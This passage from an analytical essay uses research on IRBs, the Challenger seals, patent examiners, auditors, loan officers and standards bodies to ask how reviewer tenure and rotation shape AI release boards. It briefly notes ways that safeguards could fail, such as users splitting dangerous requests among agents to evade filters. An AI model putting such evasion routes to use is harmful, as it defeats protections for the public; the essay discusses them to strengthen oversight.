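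Candilis and colleagues infer that smaller boards might do the same work equally well. That may be true of routine studies. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out that members may be silent because a proposal is conventional, but it also warns that a few members often dominate through authority, expertise or personality. Counting how much each member speaks can't show which of these explains a colleague's silence. It also gives little credit to a member who rarely speaks but asks a question nobody else had considered.

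For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) recorded 17 meetings attended by members from outside the institution. They interviewed 15 of these members and 152 other members and staff. The outsiders were rarely primary reviewers and felt hesitant about the job. As second or third reviewers, they took less part than other members in those roles. But they played a markedly greater role in discussions of applications they had not been assigned, where they concentrated on what the researchers would tell participants before asking for consent. Lidz and colleagues concluded that the outsiders offered a nonscientist's view more than they represented the local community.

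If an outsider finds a consent form confusing, the form has a fault that a scientist who knows all the words may be unable to see. The outsider is less likely to notice that a drug resembles an older one only superficially. An AI company that put one layperson on its release board could expect better questions about what it tells users, but probably not a challenge to the claim that a new model is much like the last one.

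Other recordings give an idea of what boards discuss out of habit. *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (2012), which Lidz also led, covers 20 meetings at ten leading medical centres between November 2006 and July 2009. The team compared the discussions with the criteria in the federal regulations. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises what they found in 104 reviews:

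| What the boards did | Share |
|---|---|
| Asked for changes to the consent document | 88% of reviews |
| Did not compare risks with benefits | 50% of reviews |
| Did not discuss ways to reduce risk | 21% of reviews of studies that carried more than minimal risk |

The boards may have skipped some subjects because the written application had already settled them, so the figures don't prove that half the decisions ignored risk. Still, the boards most consistently discussed a document that every study has and that members can improve line by line. They less consistently discussed the comparison of risks and benefits, which requires fresh judgement each time. A release board could develop a similar habit if it spent its meetings editing the wording of a safety report and accepted the report's main comparison without question.

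### The missing evidence on length of service

None of these recordings compares long-serving members with new ones. No published study appears to examine whether IRB members or chairs become stricter, more lenient or more accurate with time on the board, or whether veterans bring up past cases more often than newcomers. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* collected 198 empirical papers on research ethics review, 45 of which analysed the composition of boards, but the review doesn't list length of service among its themes.

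Most of the available figures describe how long members stay. Klitzman cites an earlier survey of 32 nonscientists and outside members from 11 IRBs, who had served for an average of 8.4 years. As many as 88% of them had at times felt intimidated or disrespected by the board's scientists, so years of service evidently don't guarantee confidence. But the IRB leaders Klitzman interviewed often found it hard to keep such members, and Klitzman suspects many leave early because they feel unprepared or overwhelmed.

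Both could be right, because a survey of current members tends to overrepresent people who stay longer. Suppose a board has two outside seats, and one person holds the first for 20 years while ten people in turn hold the second for two years each. Those 11 people serve an average of 3.6 years, but a survey on any given day would include only two of them, whose full service would average 11 years. A company that published the average tenure of its current release board could mislead outsiders in the same way.

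### The seals on the space shuttle

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known account of experts who treated past survival as a standard. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold, and hot gas had burned through. Vaughan reconstructed how engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had come to accept damage to these rings.

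The engineers had designed the joint so that hot gas would not erode the rings at all, but after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, they found erosion. They ran tests and calculated that a ring could lose a good deal more material and still work, with a second ring as a backup, so they classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted and again found reasons to go on. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Each safe return strengthened the argument for the next launch, even though the seals were not behaving as designed.

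Vaughan found no conspiracy to break safety rules. The engineers documented the damage and took it through NASA's formal reviews, which makes the case more worrying for a conscientious release board than if managers had been reckless.

The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying unless the seals were at 53°F or warmer, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged them. The same engineers had supported launches after earlier damage, some of which had occurred in warm weather. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

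The participants looked mainly at flights with damaged seals, and among those they saw no obvious link between damage and temperature. The comparison also needed the flights without damage, which people had least reason to remember. The presidential commission that investigated the accident included them and found that only four of the 21 launches in air temperatures of 61°F or above had damaged seals, while every colder launch did.

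Vaughan's explanation is mainly about the organisation, so veterans shouldn't take all the blame. An engineer who joined in 1985 would have read reports that called the seal damage acceptable and learned that standard as part of the job. Experience had made Roger Boisjoly, one of the strongest opponents of the Challenger launch, more worried. He had worked on the seals for years and had warned Thiokol's management the previous summer that a failure could be catastrophic.

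The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 is also evidence against replacing people as a solution. Foam had broken off the fuel tank and struck shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and NASA had gradually come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. The accident's investigators, whom Vaughan assisted, saw clear similarities to *Challenger*, even though a great many of NASA's staff had been replaced in the 17 years between the accidents.

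Still, veterans may also hold on to a precedent to protect their reputations, a motive Prendergast and Stole describe. A newcomer who inherits a bad standard from the files doesn't share that motive, so new members might help if the older ones are protecting themselves. They would help much less if all members are relying on the same files, which make the standard look sound.

### Reusing an earlier model's safety case

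A company that releases models every few months has good reason to start each safety case from the last one. Much of the argument will still hold, and reviewers can spend their time on what has changed. But they may reuse the old conclusion without checking the reasons for it.

Suppose a company's earlier model was safe enough in biology for three reasons, and the company now wants to reuse that safety case for a more capable model:

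| What made the earlier model safe | Why it was true | What may have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners couldn't complete a dangerous procedure with its help | The model lost track of long tasks | The new model can work on one task for days |
| A filter stopped most dangerous requests | Users sent each request whole | Users can split a request among several AI agents |
| Users got only text | The company sold only a chatbot | The new model can order supplies online |

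The two models might have similar scores on a short biology quiz and identical filters. A reviewer who compared only those would think the models were much alike, even though all three reasons had failed. If the board asks about each reason in turn, even a junior member can see what needs testing. Google DeepMind's safety cases and OpenAI's Safeguards Reports could make this easier than it is for most IRBs, because they put the original argument in writing. But they may not record why reviewers accepted the argument or which objections the reviewers rejected.

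Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a gradual rise in risk, a problem much like the one with the shuttle's seals. Suppose 10% of beginners can complete a dangerous laboratory task with the first model's help, and the board accepts any new model that raises the figure by no more than four percentage points. After five releases, the figure could be 30%. No single comparison would have looked alarming, but the risk the board tolerates would have tripled. A member who had been there from the start might notice this, but a newcomer who had read only the latest safety case could not. The board could also catch it without long-serving members by comparing every new model with both the first model and its predecessor.

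Comparing a new model with an earlier one can mislead a board even when the safeguards have improved. In OpenAI's tests with forbidden hacking requests, the share that got through fell from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a factor of nearly five. But Astra is also much more capable at hacking. If each answer that got through did ten times as much damage, the expected harm from the same set of requests would roughly double. A board that treated the older model's release as a precedent, and asked only whether the new safeguards were at least as good, would miss this.

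The staff who write a safety case usually choose which earlier model to compare the new one with, just as IRB applicants choose which similar studies to cite. They may pick the closest match in good faith and still overlook the difference that matters. A veteran who remembers an awkward earlier case can suggest a better comparison, which may be one of the most useful contributions of long service on a release board. The same veteran could do harm by telling colleagues that the board settled the question two years ago. Past releases deserve less weight the more a new model differs from them, as in the case of the reviewer with 60 harmless releases. Someone therefore has to explain how the new model differs before the board can decide how much weight to give past releases.

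Precedent can also make a board too strict. An IRB may keep requiring a counsellor even though no teenager has ever called one, and a release board may keep a restriction that it imposed when the company's filters were much weaker. Some boards might set expiry dates on their precedents so that members have to review them. But members would still need to know why they made the original decision, or they could renew a useless restriction or a dangerous permission.

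## How familiarity with the applicant changes a reviewer's strictness

Insiders on a release board judge the work of colleagues they know, often every few months. This familiarity can make them stricter, because they learn where a team's problems tend to hide and whose reassurances to discount. It can also make them more lenient, because they come to trust the team or because a harsh verdict would cast doubt on their own earlier approvals. A veteran who says the board settled a question two years ago may therefore be protecting colleagues or their own record, as well as a precedent.

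A reviewer's experience in the job is different from their experience with one applicant. An inspector with ten years in the job may be visiting a particular factory for the first time. On a company's release board, both kinds of experience usually grow together, since every model comes from the same company. Patent examiners, factory auditors and bank officers deal with many applicants, so researchers can partly separate the effects of each.

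### Patent examiners who search less

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention is new and non-obvious enough to deserve a patent. They search for earlier inventions, known as prior art, and usually reject an application at first. The applicant then narrows it or disputes the rejection. Supervisors assign applications by technology, not by applicant, so an examiner's years of service mostly measure tenure in the role rather than familiarity with particular applicants.

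Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, followed 9,960 applications from January 2001, handled by about 2,800 examiners. Examiners with at least eight years' service granted patents 11 percentage points more often than newcomers in the same technical unit. They also searched less. Newcomers added about 6.5 earlier patents to the list of prior art for each patent they granted, and veterans added 1.7 fewer.

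Among successful applications, veterans were 13 percentage points more likely to have approved the first version without any rejection. Skill at quickly steering applicants towards a sound, narrower version might lead veterans to grant more patents, but it can't explain these approvals.

Veterans don't seem to have received easier cases, since most supervisors told the researchers that they assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number. About 2,700 of the inventors had also applied for a European patent. In these cases, veterans and newcomers were about equally likely to grant applications that the European office had accepted, but veterans were 12 percentage points more likely to grant those it had rejected. Lemley and Sampat don't assume that the European office was right, but extra false clearances would produce this pattern. Examiners who were about to leave granted patents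 as often as those who stayed, so the departure of strict examiners probably doesn't explain the result either.

Several possible causes remained. Veterans might have fallen behind in their fields or become careless once nobody checked their work. They also had higher quotas, and Lemley and Sampat couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the quotas.

### How promotion cuts the time for a review

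Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, separated the effects of workload from those of length of service. The figures below come from an earlier version of their paper. Each promotion cuts an examiner's time per application by roughly 10–15%. For an application about artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at pay grade 7 gets 45.1 hours and one at grade 14 gets 23.4.

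Examiners who are short of time are more likely to approve an application because the law presumes that it deserves a patent unless they give reasons why not. Approval requires almost no explanation, but to reject an invention as obvious, an examiner may have to find several earlier inventions and explain why somebody would have combined them.

Frakes and Wasserman tracked about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications, comparing each examiner's decisions before and after promotions. Promotions don't come at fixed intervals, so the researchers could separate the effect of promotion from that of years served. Rising from grade 7 to grade 14 raised an examiner's grant rate by about 10 percentage points with years of service held constant. With grade held constant, grant rates were 7.7 points higher after four or five years of service than in the first two, but the difference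 had disappeared after 14 years.

By these estimates, an examiner who reaches grade 14 and stays long enough will have a grant rate about 10 percentage points higher than at the start, and nearly all of that increase comes with the promotions. Lemley and Sampat found a similar difference, 11 points, between veterans and newcomers. Some of Frakes and Wasserman's other tests suggest that longer service alone makes examiners stricter.

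The last promotions give examiners less time and also end senior colleagues' checks on their decisions. But grant rates rose after the lower promotions too, which didn't change supervision. The extra patents seem weaker, since inventors whose US patents came from promoted examiners were less likely to get patents for the same inventions in Europe and Japan.

Cockburn, Kortum and Stern's *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?* (2003) found no evidence that an examiner's experience or workload affected the chance that the federal appeals court for patents would later find a patent invalid. However, few patents reach that court, and those that do are unusual.

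If veterans on a release board missed more hazards than newcomers, it might be because they, like senior patent examiners, have less time to read. Replacing them would do little good if their successors had equally little time. Frakes and Wasserman propose giving patent examiners more time, particularly at the higher grades (Hamilton Project, 2023).

Haste would favour release most strongly when the objector bears the burden of proof. Once that burden shifts to the company, a reviewer without time to check the safeguards should in principle withhold approval.

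### Factory auditors who return

In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits. A few weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions. Clothing, toy and electronics brands rely on such auditors to check their suppliers for violations such as child labour, excessive hours and blocked exits.

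*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The study compared each factory with itself over time, so differences between auditors can't be explained by some of them visiting worse factories.

| Feature of the audit | Effect on violations recorded |
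|---|---|
| The team includes somebody who has audited this factory before | 4% fewer |
| The longest-serving member has five years at the auditing company instead of none | Roughly a quarter more |
| The best-trained member has taken one more course in auditing | 2% more |
| The factory or its agent pays for the audit, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |

The figure for five years' service is calculated from the study's rounded estimates, which also imply that the benefit of experience levels off after about nine years. A graduate degree made no clear difference, so specific training seems to have helped more than general education.

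Factories tend to improve after each audit, so returning auditors would find fewer violations even if they stayed fully alert. Short and colleagues adjusted for this by accounting for how many audits the factory had already had. The company chose auditors mainly for their languages and availability, so it is less likely to have sent familiar auditors to factories that were about to improve.

Returning auditors may have become friendly with the managers, or they may have rechecked the problems they had found last time and missed new ones. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but a release board would need a different remedy for each. A reviewer who caught a weak filter in one model might check the filter first in the next and have little attention left for an unfamiliar hazard. That reviewer might need a colleague who starts somewhere else, rather than more independence.

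Nobody knew the true number of violations, so a higher count doesn't always mean a better audit. Earlier research on government inspectors suggests that new inspectors record every small violation, while experienced ones sometimes leave out those that seem harmless. If the factory auditors did the same, the count would understate how much experience improved their ability to find problems.

In these audits, experience in the role increased the number of violations found much more than familiarity with the factory reduced it. Replacing a veteran who knows the factory with a beginner would therefore probably mean finding fewer violations, while having two veterans swap factories would probably mean finding slightly more.

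Helen Marsh, the invented vice-president, has long been familiar with the applicant but has little practice as a reviewer, which is the less helpful combination. Someone from an outside group that tests models for several companies could have years of practice and little history with any one of them. Marsh's salary and shares also resemble the arrangement in which the factory pays for the audit, which had twice the effect of using a returning auditor.

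### Loan officers who expect a successor

Familiarity creates a different problem when reviewers must report on something they helped bring about. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied loan officers at a large multinational bank in Argentina. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a business and then rated its risk each month. A bad rating warned the bank about the borrower, but it also suggested that the officer had made a poor loan.

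The bank's policy was to move officers to new borrowers after about three years. A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical model shows why this could make officers more honest. Suppose the bank has 400 officers, half of them skilled, and each manages one loan. A skilled officer's loan has an 80% chance of being sound, and if it goes bad, the officer has a 75% chance of noticing. For the other officers, the chances are 20% and 25%. The bank can't observe skill, so it judges officers by what they report and assumes they report any trouble they notice.

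| What happens | Skilled officers | Other officers | Chance that the officer is skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer reports a bad loan | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| The officer reports nothing, and no successor comes | 170 | 160 | 52% |
| The officer reports nothing, and a successor finds a bad loan | 5 | 60 | 8% |
| The officer reports nothing, and a successor finds no problem | 165 | 100 | 62% |

An officer who notices trouble with a loan and expects no successor does better by keeping quiet, because silence gives a reputation of 52% and honesty only 43%. A successor who is about to take over didn't make the loan, so they can report the trouble without shame and look perceptive for finding it. If the successor has an even chance of spotting the trouble, an officer who hides it will end up with either 8% or 62%. The average is 35%, so honesty is now the better choice at 43%.

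The officer still has a reason to wait until the handover is near, because the borrower might recover before then. The model therefore predicts that officers will rate borrowers too generously in the middle of an assignment and more honestly towards the end.

The bank's records fit this prediction. A 2008 draft of the study covers 100 officers, 1,248 businesses and 4,191 pairings of the two. At the end of an officer's second year with a borrower, businesses with the second-safest rating were no more likely to default than those with the safest, after the researchers adjusted for other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, the gap was 28 percentage points. In the second year, officers presumably still knew what they had learned about their borrowers, so they probably left some of it out of their ratings.

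Several checks support this explanation. A computer also rated the businesses from their accounts and repayment records, and its ratings became no more accurate in the third year, so default hadn't become easier to predict. The bank didn't always enforce its rule, so some officers stayed with their borrowers after three years. Their ratings had also improved before then, which suggests that expecting a successor was enough to improve them.

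Officers had good reason to fear exposure. Those who downgraded a borrower in the third year later managed about 15% fewer businesses. When a successor revealed the bad news instead, the first officer's career suffered several times more damage, although the draft's estimates are inconsistent. New officers who reported trouble within six months of taking over did not face this penalty.

The prospect of a successor didn't change how the oldest quarter of loan officers rated their borrowers. These officers were over 38 and probably had established reputations, so one bad loan could do them less harm. Many release reviewers at AI companies are founders, executives or distinguished outsiders, and the prospect of a successor might likewise do little to make them more candid. It could have more effect on a younger reviewer who had approved the previous model and was still building a career.

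### When a successor can't check

A similar three-year rule did harm at a bank in India. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) examined 43,771 loans that 44 officers at 14 rural branches made to farmers between 2005 and 2012. Each farmer had to repay the whole loan after 12 months, so officers could predict which loans would come due under a successor.

The chance of a missed repayment was 10% higher for loans from the last six months of an officer's expected time at a branch, 18% higher for the last three months and 22% higher for the last month. Of all the loans, 63% had missed repayments.

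Businesses in Argentina kept accounts that a new officer could inspect. The Indian farmers rarely had financial records, so officers relied on impressions of a farmer's honesty, family support and plans. If a loan failed, the bank couldn't tell whether the first officer had chosen the borrower badly or the second had neglected to follow up. Bhowal and colleagues think both officers therefore made less effort.

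They also considered whether moving officers had broken useful relationships with borrowers, a cost that Drexler and Schoar (2014) examine in *Do Relationships Matter?*. Lost relationships can't be the whole explanation, because loans went bad more often even when the officer unexpectedly stayed. The effect was also no smaller for farmers the officer hadn't dealt with before.

The threat of exposure also made the same Indian officers more careful, but only in the part of their job that a successor could check. The bank had a record of each farmer's past repayments, and officers nearing the end of their tenure lent less often to farmers who had defaulted before.

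An organisation can still lose relationships when its staff move. In *Bankers on the Move*, D'Andrea and Stivella (2025) tracked bank managers who changed employers. Businesses that a manager had dealt with were three times more likely to start borrowing from the manager's new bank. This suggests that some of the trust or knowledge belonged to the manager, although it doesn't show that the old bank made worse decisions afterwards.

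A new member of a release board can repeat a test or reread a safety case and find what a predecessor played down. The new member will find it much harder to check the predecessor's feeling that a strange result wasn't worth pursuing, or that one team's assurances deserved less trust than another's. Reviewers have to rely more on such impressions when a risk is novel, because they may have no agreed test for it. Rotating reviewers could therefore make them more candid about hazards they can measure but no more careful about unfamiliar ones. Those who expect to leave soon might even put less effort into following up a vague worry, since nobody could later show that they had ignored it.

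## How standards bodies and other standing committees renew their members

Unlike loan officers in a bank branch, members of a standing committee reach judgements together, so replacing one can change how the rest work. An organisation that wants fresh views has to decide how many members to replace at once and who should choose their successors. Two standards bodies and a US biosecurity board have handled this in very different ways, and a study of research teams gives some idea of what happens when a group stays together for years.

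### Who stays long enough to become senior

When critics leave an organisation, as Jan Leike left OpenAI, the people who become senior are mostly comfortable with its past choices. Departures alone could therefore change a board.

Suppose that half of a company's new reviewers are inclined to object to releases and half to approve them. Each year 30% of the objectors leave, but only 10% of the approvers, and the company fills every vacancy from an equal mix of the two. In the long run, the board will look like this:

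| Group | Share who are objectors |
|---|---|
| New appointees | 50% |
| Whole board, with no term limit | 25% |
| Members who have served at least five years | 9% |
| Whole board, if everyone must leave after four years | 42% |

In this example, members' views don't change however long they serve. A four-year limit helps because it removes approvers who would otherwise accumulate. It wouldn't help if the company had stopped appointing objectors. Short renewable terms could make things worse, because whoever appoints the members can drop a critic at each renewal without dismissing anyone.

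Real reviewers may not behave like this. Some critics stay because they think the board needs them, and some contented members leave for better jobs. Strict patent examiners, for example, don't seem to have quit in unusually high numbers.

A company with enough records could compare the first-year votes of board members who later left with those of members who stayed. If those who left had objected more often from the start, their departures would explain part of the veterans' leniency. If the two groups had started out alike, the company should look for something that changed during their service. Neither result would show that the critics had been right, since some may have left after pressing for unwarranted vetoes.

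### The internet standards body that draws lots

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that computers use to exchange data over the internet. Each year it draws ten volunteers by lot to be the voting members of a nominating committee. The committee fills vacant leadership posts, so the IETF's leaders don't choose their own successors. The details below come from *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood), a set of rules that the IETF has since updated.

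Under those rules, a volunteer must have attended at least three of the last five IETF meetings. There are three meetings a year, so somebody who first came a year ago could qualify. People who already sit on the leadership bodies can't volunteer, and no more than two of the ten people drawn may have the same main employer. The draw must use random data that nobody can know before the day, and outsiders must be able to check that it was fair. The committee then asks IETF participants for comments on the candidates, including how well the current office-holders have done, and keeps these confidential.

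A lottery gives newcomers influence roughly in proportion to their numbers. If one volunteer in five is fairly new, a committee of ten drawn by lot will include at least one newcomer about 89% of the time, but newcomers will form a majority less than 1% of the time.

The lottery can't select an engineer who stopped attending after losing an argument, so departures shape the pool before the draw. An AI company that drew lots among its remaining safety staff would have the same problem.

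Veterans also keep a good deal of influence at the IETF. The previous year's chair advises the nominating committee, and the main leadership groups have no term limits, though the committee may consider length of service. It must choose either the incumbent "or a superior candidate", which seems to favour the incumbent when two people look equally good. For the steering group, which approves standards for publication, the committee's choices also need the consent of another leadership body, the Internet Architecture Board. Current leaders can therefore block a candidate but can't appoint one themselves.

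Members of both groups serve two-year terms, and about half the seats come up for review each year. When two people share responsibility for an area, the committee can give one of them a term of up to three years so that they aren't both reviewed at the same time. The official term doesn't show how long people actually serve, and the same is true of OpenAI's one-year terms. If the committee kept three out of four incumbents at each review, the average member would serve for eight years.

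None of this shows that a randomly selected committee picks better leaders. Testing this would require comparing the IETF with a similar body whose leaders choose their successors, but standards bodies differ in so many other ways that the result would be hard to interpret.

### Term limits at the accounting board

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes accounting rules for American companies, uses term limits instead. Its seven full-time members serve five-year terms, according to the Financial Accounting Foundation (2026), whose trustees appoint them. Thomson Reuters' *FASB Chair Hopefuls Face a Conflicts Test Tougher Than Congress* explains that a member can be eligible for a second term, and Accounting Today's *James Kroeker reappointed as FASB vice chair* describes one member's second term as "final". An ordinary member therefore leaves after ten years at most.

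Promotion can extend a member's total time on a board. Deloitte's *Hillary Salo Appointed as Chair of FASB* (2026) reports that Salo, who already sits on the board, will chair it from July 2027 to June 2034. She will serve those seven years in addition to her time as an ordinary member. If a term limit restarts with a new title, the most influential person on a board may also be one of its longest-serving members.

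*Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting* (Allen and Ramanna, 2013) tested whether members' length of service and earlier careers were related to the standards they proposed. Allen and Ramanna examined 149 draft standards that FASB issued between 1973 and 2007. They also collected biographical details on all 39 people who served on the board in that period and on the 41 commissioners of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that gives FASB its authority.

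They chose to compare the drafts on two qualities, reliability and relevance, which accountants often have to trade against each other. If a company bought an office building for $1 million in 1995, the purchase price is reliable because anyone can check it against the contract, but it may have little to do with what the building is worth now. An estimate of the current price is more relevant to an investor, but easier to get wrong or manipulate.

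To avoid relying on their own opinions, Allen and Ramanna used 908 letters that the largest auditing firms had sent to FASB about the drafts. They looked for the first place in each letter where the firm warned that a draft would make accounts less reliable, assuming that auditors raise their most serious worries early. A 1,000-word letter with its first such warning at word 200 would score 1 − 200 / 1,000, or 0.8. Letters with no warning scored 0, and the average score was 0.07.

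Drafts from boards with longer average service drew more of these warnings. When FASB's average tenure was one standard deviation higher, the score was higher by about 30% of its mean, which is only about 0.02 points. The equivalent difference for the SEC's average tenure was 38%. Neither body's average tenure was related to how relevant the auditors thought the drafts were.

Allen and Ramanna set out two opposing economic theories about long service among regulators. George Stigler argued that regulators grow too close to the industry they regulate, while Clare Leaver argued that longer terms protect them from political pressure and so improve their decisions. The extra warnings fit Stigler's theory if less reliable accounts are worse accounts, but a board may reasonably give up some reliability to gain relevance. Auditors also have their own reason to complain, because unreliable figures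 expose them to lawsuits.

The link with tenure was fragile. For FASB members, it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers did not adjust for stock market conditions. Neither FASB's tenure nor the SEC's remained significant once they accounted for political affiliations. Tenure also made no clear difference when two research assistants, rather than the auditors, judged the drafts, although this may be because that test was missing many drafts from FASB's early years.

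Members' earlier careers had a much stronger association with the drafts. Boards with more people from investment banks and investment management firms proposed standards that the auditors saw as more relevant and less reliable. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of these members was associated with an increase in reliability warnings equal to about 74% of the average score. The result held when the researchers controlled for political affiliations and when the research assistants judged the drafts instead of the auditors. FASB had no members from finance until about the mid-1990s, but by 2007 they made up just under 30% of the board.

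A company that replaces its release board every few years could still get much the same decisions if it always recruits from the same profession. Five computer security experts appointed in succession might all overlook the same biological hazard.

The study can't show whether individual members changed as they served, because it averaged the characteristics of everyone on the board when a draft came out. It also can't show that the members from finance caused the change in standards. Finance was growing in importance over the same years, which may have both led the trustees to appoint people from finance and increased demand for the standards those members proposed.

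### Research teams that stop talking to outsiders

Averages can be more informative when the question is about the group itself. *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance* (Katz, 1980) studied what happens to a team when the same people work together for a long time. It covered 50 teams in a large American company's research laboratory, where 345 engineers and scientists worked. Katz measured a team's age by the average time its current members had worked on it, so an old project with new staff counted as a young team. The average ranged from a few months to almost 13 years.

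Nine senior managers rated the teams they knew on a scale from 1 to 7, considering budgets and schedules as well as innovation, adaptability and cooperation with the rest of the company. Ratings were highest for teams whose members had been together for an average of two to four years. They were significantly lower for teams averaging less than 1.5 years, and also lower for teams averaging five years or more.

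Teams that had been together longer also had older members, but this didn't seem to explain the decline. The time people had spent on the team still predicted its rating after Katz adjusted for their age and years at the laboratory, and those two factors added nothing to the prediction once the others were included. This suggests that an experienced company insider who has just joined a release board may not bring the problems of a board that has sat together for years.

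On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, Katz also had every team member list the colleagues and outsiders they had discussed their work with. Members of long-established teams talked less to one another, to other divisions such as marketing and manufacturing, and to professionals outside the company. Their contact with the rest of the laboratory and with suppliers didn't change much.

Katz suggests that this happens gradually. Members settle into fixed roles and learn what to expect of each other, so they have less to discuss. They also come to prefer people who share their views and grow attached to methods that an outsider might question. *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1980), which covers the same kind of team, describes an attitude familiar to engineers, in which a stable group starts to believe it has a monopoly on knowledge in its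 field. A release board with this attitude might dismiss a warning from an outside laboratory before checking whether it was true.

Adding a single newcomer may not be enough to refresh an old board. Katz found that people with less than five years on their team communicated quite differently depending on how long the team as a whole had been together. They may have picked up their colleagues' habits, or long-established teams may have recruited people who already suited them. Katz also found no clear relationship between the spread of tenure within a team and its performance. The measure was crude, though, and Katz recommended studying more specific differences, such as those between managers and their subordinates.

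*Project Performance and Group Longevity*, which used data from 50 research groups, argues that long-serving groups tend to get worse when they isolate themselves from important sources of information. If so, a board could keep its experienced members and focus on maintaining their contact with outsiders. In the development teams Katz describes, certain members known as "gatekeepers" followed work elsewhere and explained it to colleagues in terms that suited the team's project. Someone on a release board could do the same with outside research on AI hazards.

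Katz compared different teams at one time rather than following the same teams as they aged, so the study can't establish why the older teams did worse. Managers might have moved the best engineers to new projects, leaving the older teams with less able members on average. The older teams might also have been working on mature products with little left to discover, and so had less reason to talk to outsiders. In addition, the managers were rating how well teams carried out their own projects, which is rather different from how well a board notices dangers in somebody else's.

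The best length of service probably varies from group to group. Katz cites three earlier studies of research groups: in the oldest, performance peaked after about 16 months, and in the other two, between three and four years. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is too new for its members' average tenure to have reached five years, the point at which Katz saw lower ratings, and Anthropic's trust, with its recent arrivals, looks more like the newest teams in Katz's study. Unless frequent reviews make these groups set in their ways much faster than engineering teams, inexperience at working together is the more immediate concern.

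### Half a biosecurity board replaced at once

Boards usually try to avoid losing too much experience at once by staggering their members' terms. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on research that could do great good but could also be used to cause harm, was meant to work this way. But in July 2014, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs the board, told 11 of its 23 voting members that their service was ending.

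The board had become well known in late 2011, when it opposed publishing the full details of two studies in which scientists made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The board later reversed its advice, though its members disagreed about one of the studies, according to CIDRAP News' *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board*. It met in November 2012 and then not again for almost two years.

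The 11 members learned of the decision from a July 13 email, which said that the NIH had approved their replacements and that this "may come as welcome news!" All 11 had served on the board since it began work in 2005. James Roth, a professor of veterinary medicine, told CIDRAP News that he had served "about 9 years" of his "original 3-year term" (*NSABB chief says board's idling due to slow fed policy work*).

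The NIH called the change routine. It said advisory committees need "fresh and diverse perspectives", that it had already extended these members' terms several times, and that it had chosen whom to replace by length of service and the availability of successors. It also said it normally replaces only part of a board at a time, so that some members remember earlier work. Paul Keim, a departing member and former chair, said a few people should have left each year but this hadn't happened for two years. His explanation fits the numbers, since about six people should leave a board of 23 with four-year terms each year, and two missed years would produce a backlog of 11 or 12.

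Several members objected to the timing. Government laboratories had just admitted to mishandling anthrax and bird flu, and old smallpox samples had turned up in a government building. Begley and Morgan of Reuters quoted Michael Imperiale, one of the 11, who called it a "bizarre time to eliminate all institutional memory". Another dismissed member told them that the 11 included virtually everyone with experience of the H5N1 debate. The board's chair, Samuel Stanley, was staying on, but he had joined only about two years earlier.

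Some people suspected a political motive. David Relman, another departing member, thought the change might be related to positions that members had taken, but admitted he had no objective evidence. Richard Ebright, a biologist who wasn't on the board, told the Lincoln Daily News that the NIH clearly wanted to end scrutiny of "gain-of-function" research on viruses that could cause pandemics. This research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. Keim and Stanley both rejected the idea that the NIH had removed people for their views. Stanley said the search for new members had started 18 months to two years earlier, and Roth didn't feel he had been replaced too early.

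A more pessimistic view was that the membership hardly mattered. Pandora Report's *Is the NSABB Still Relevant to Today’s Biosecurity Challenges?* (2014) argued that the government had sidelined the board after the H5N1 dispute. Because the board would use part of its next one-day meeting to honour the departing members, the article expected it to avoid difficult subjects such as gain-of-function research.

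### What the new board did

That prediction turned out to be wrong. The meeting on October 22, 2014 included a short ceremony for the three departing members who attended, but the board then spent much of the day on gain-of-function research (NSABB, 2014). Five days earlier, the White House had paused funding for new experiments of this kind on the viruses that cause influenza, SARS and MERS, and had asked the board for advice. Ebright's fear that the NIH would end the board's scrutiny of this research didn't come true either. This doesn't show what the NIH had intended in July, because the White House acted later and in response to the laboratory accidents.

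The renewed board kept 12 experienced voting members, including Joseph Kanabrocki, who co-chaired the group that drafted the board's main report. The 11 new members couldn't vote until the government had completed their appointments. The members also had outside help. A contractor, Gryphon Scientific, assessed the risks and benefits of the research, an ethicist analysed the moral questions, and the National Academies held two public workshops. An earlier NSABB framework, approved in 2015, had set out how the risk and benefit assessment should work.

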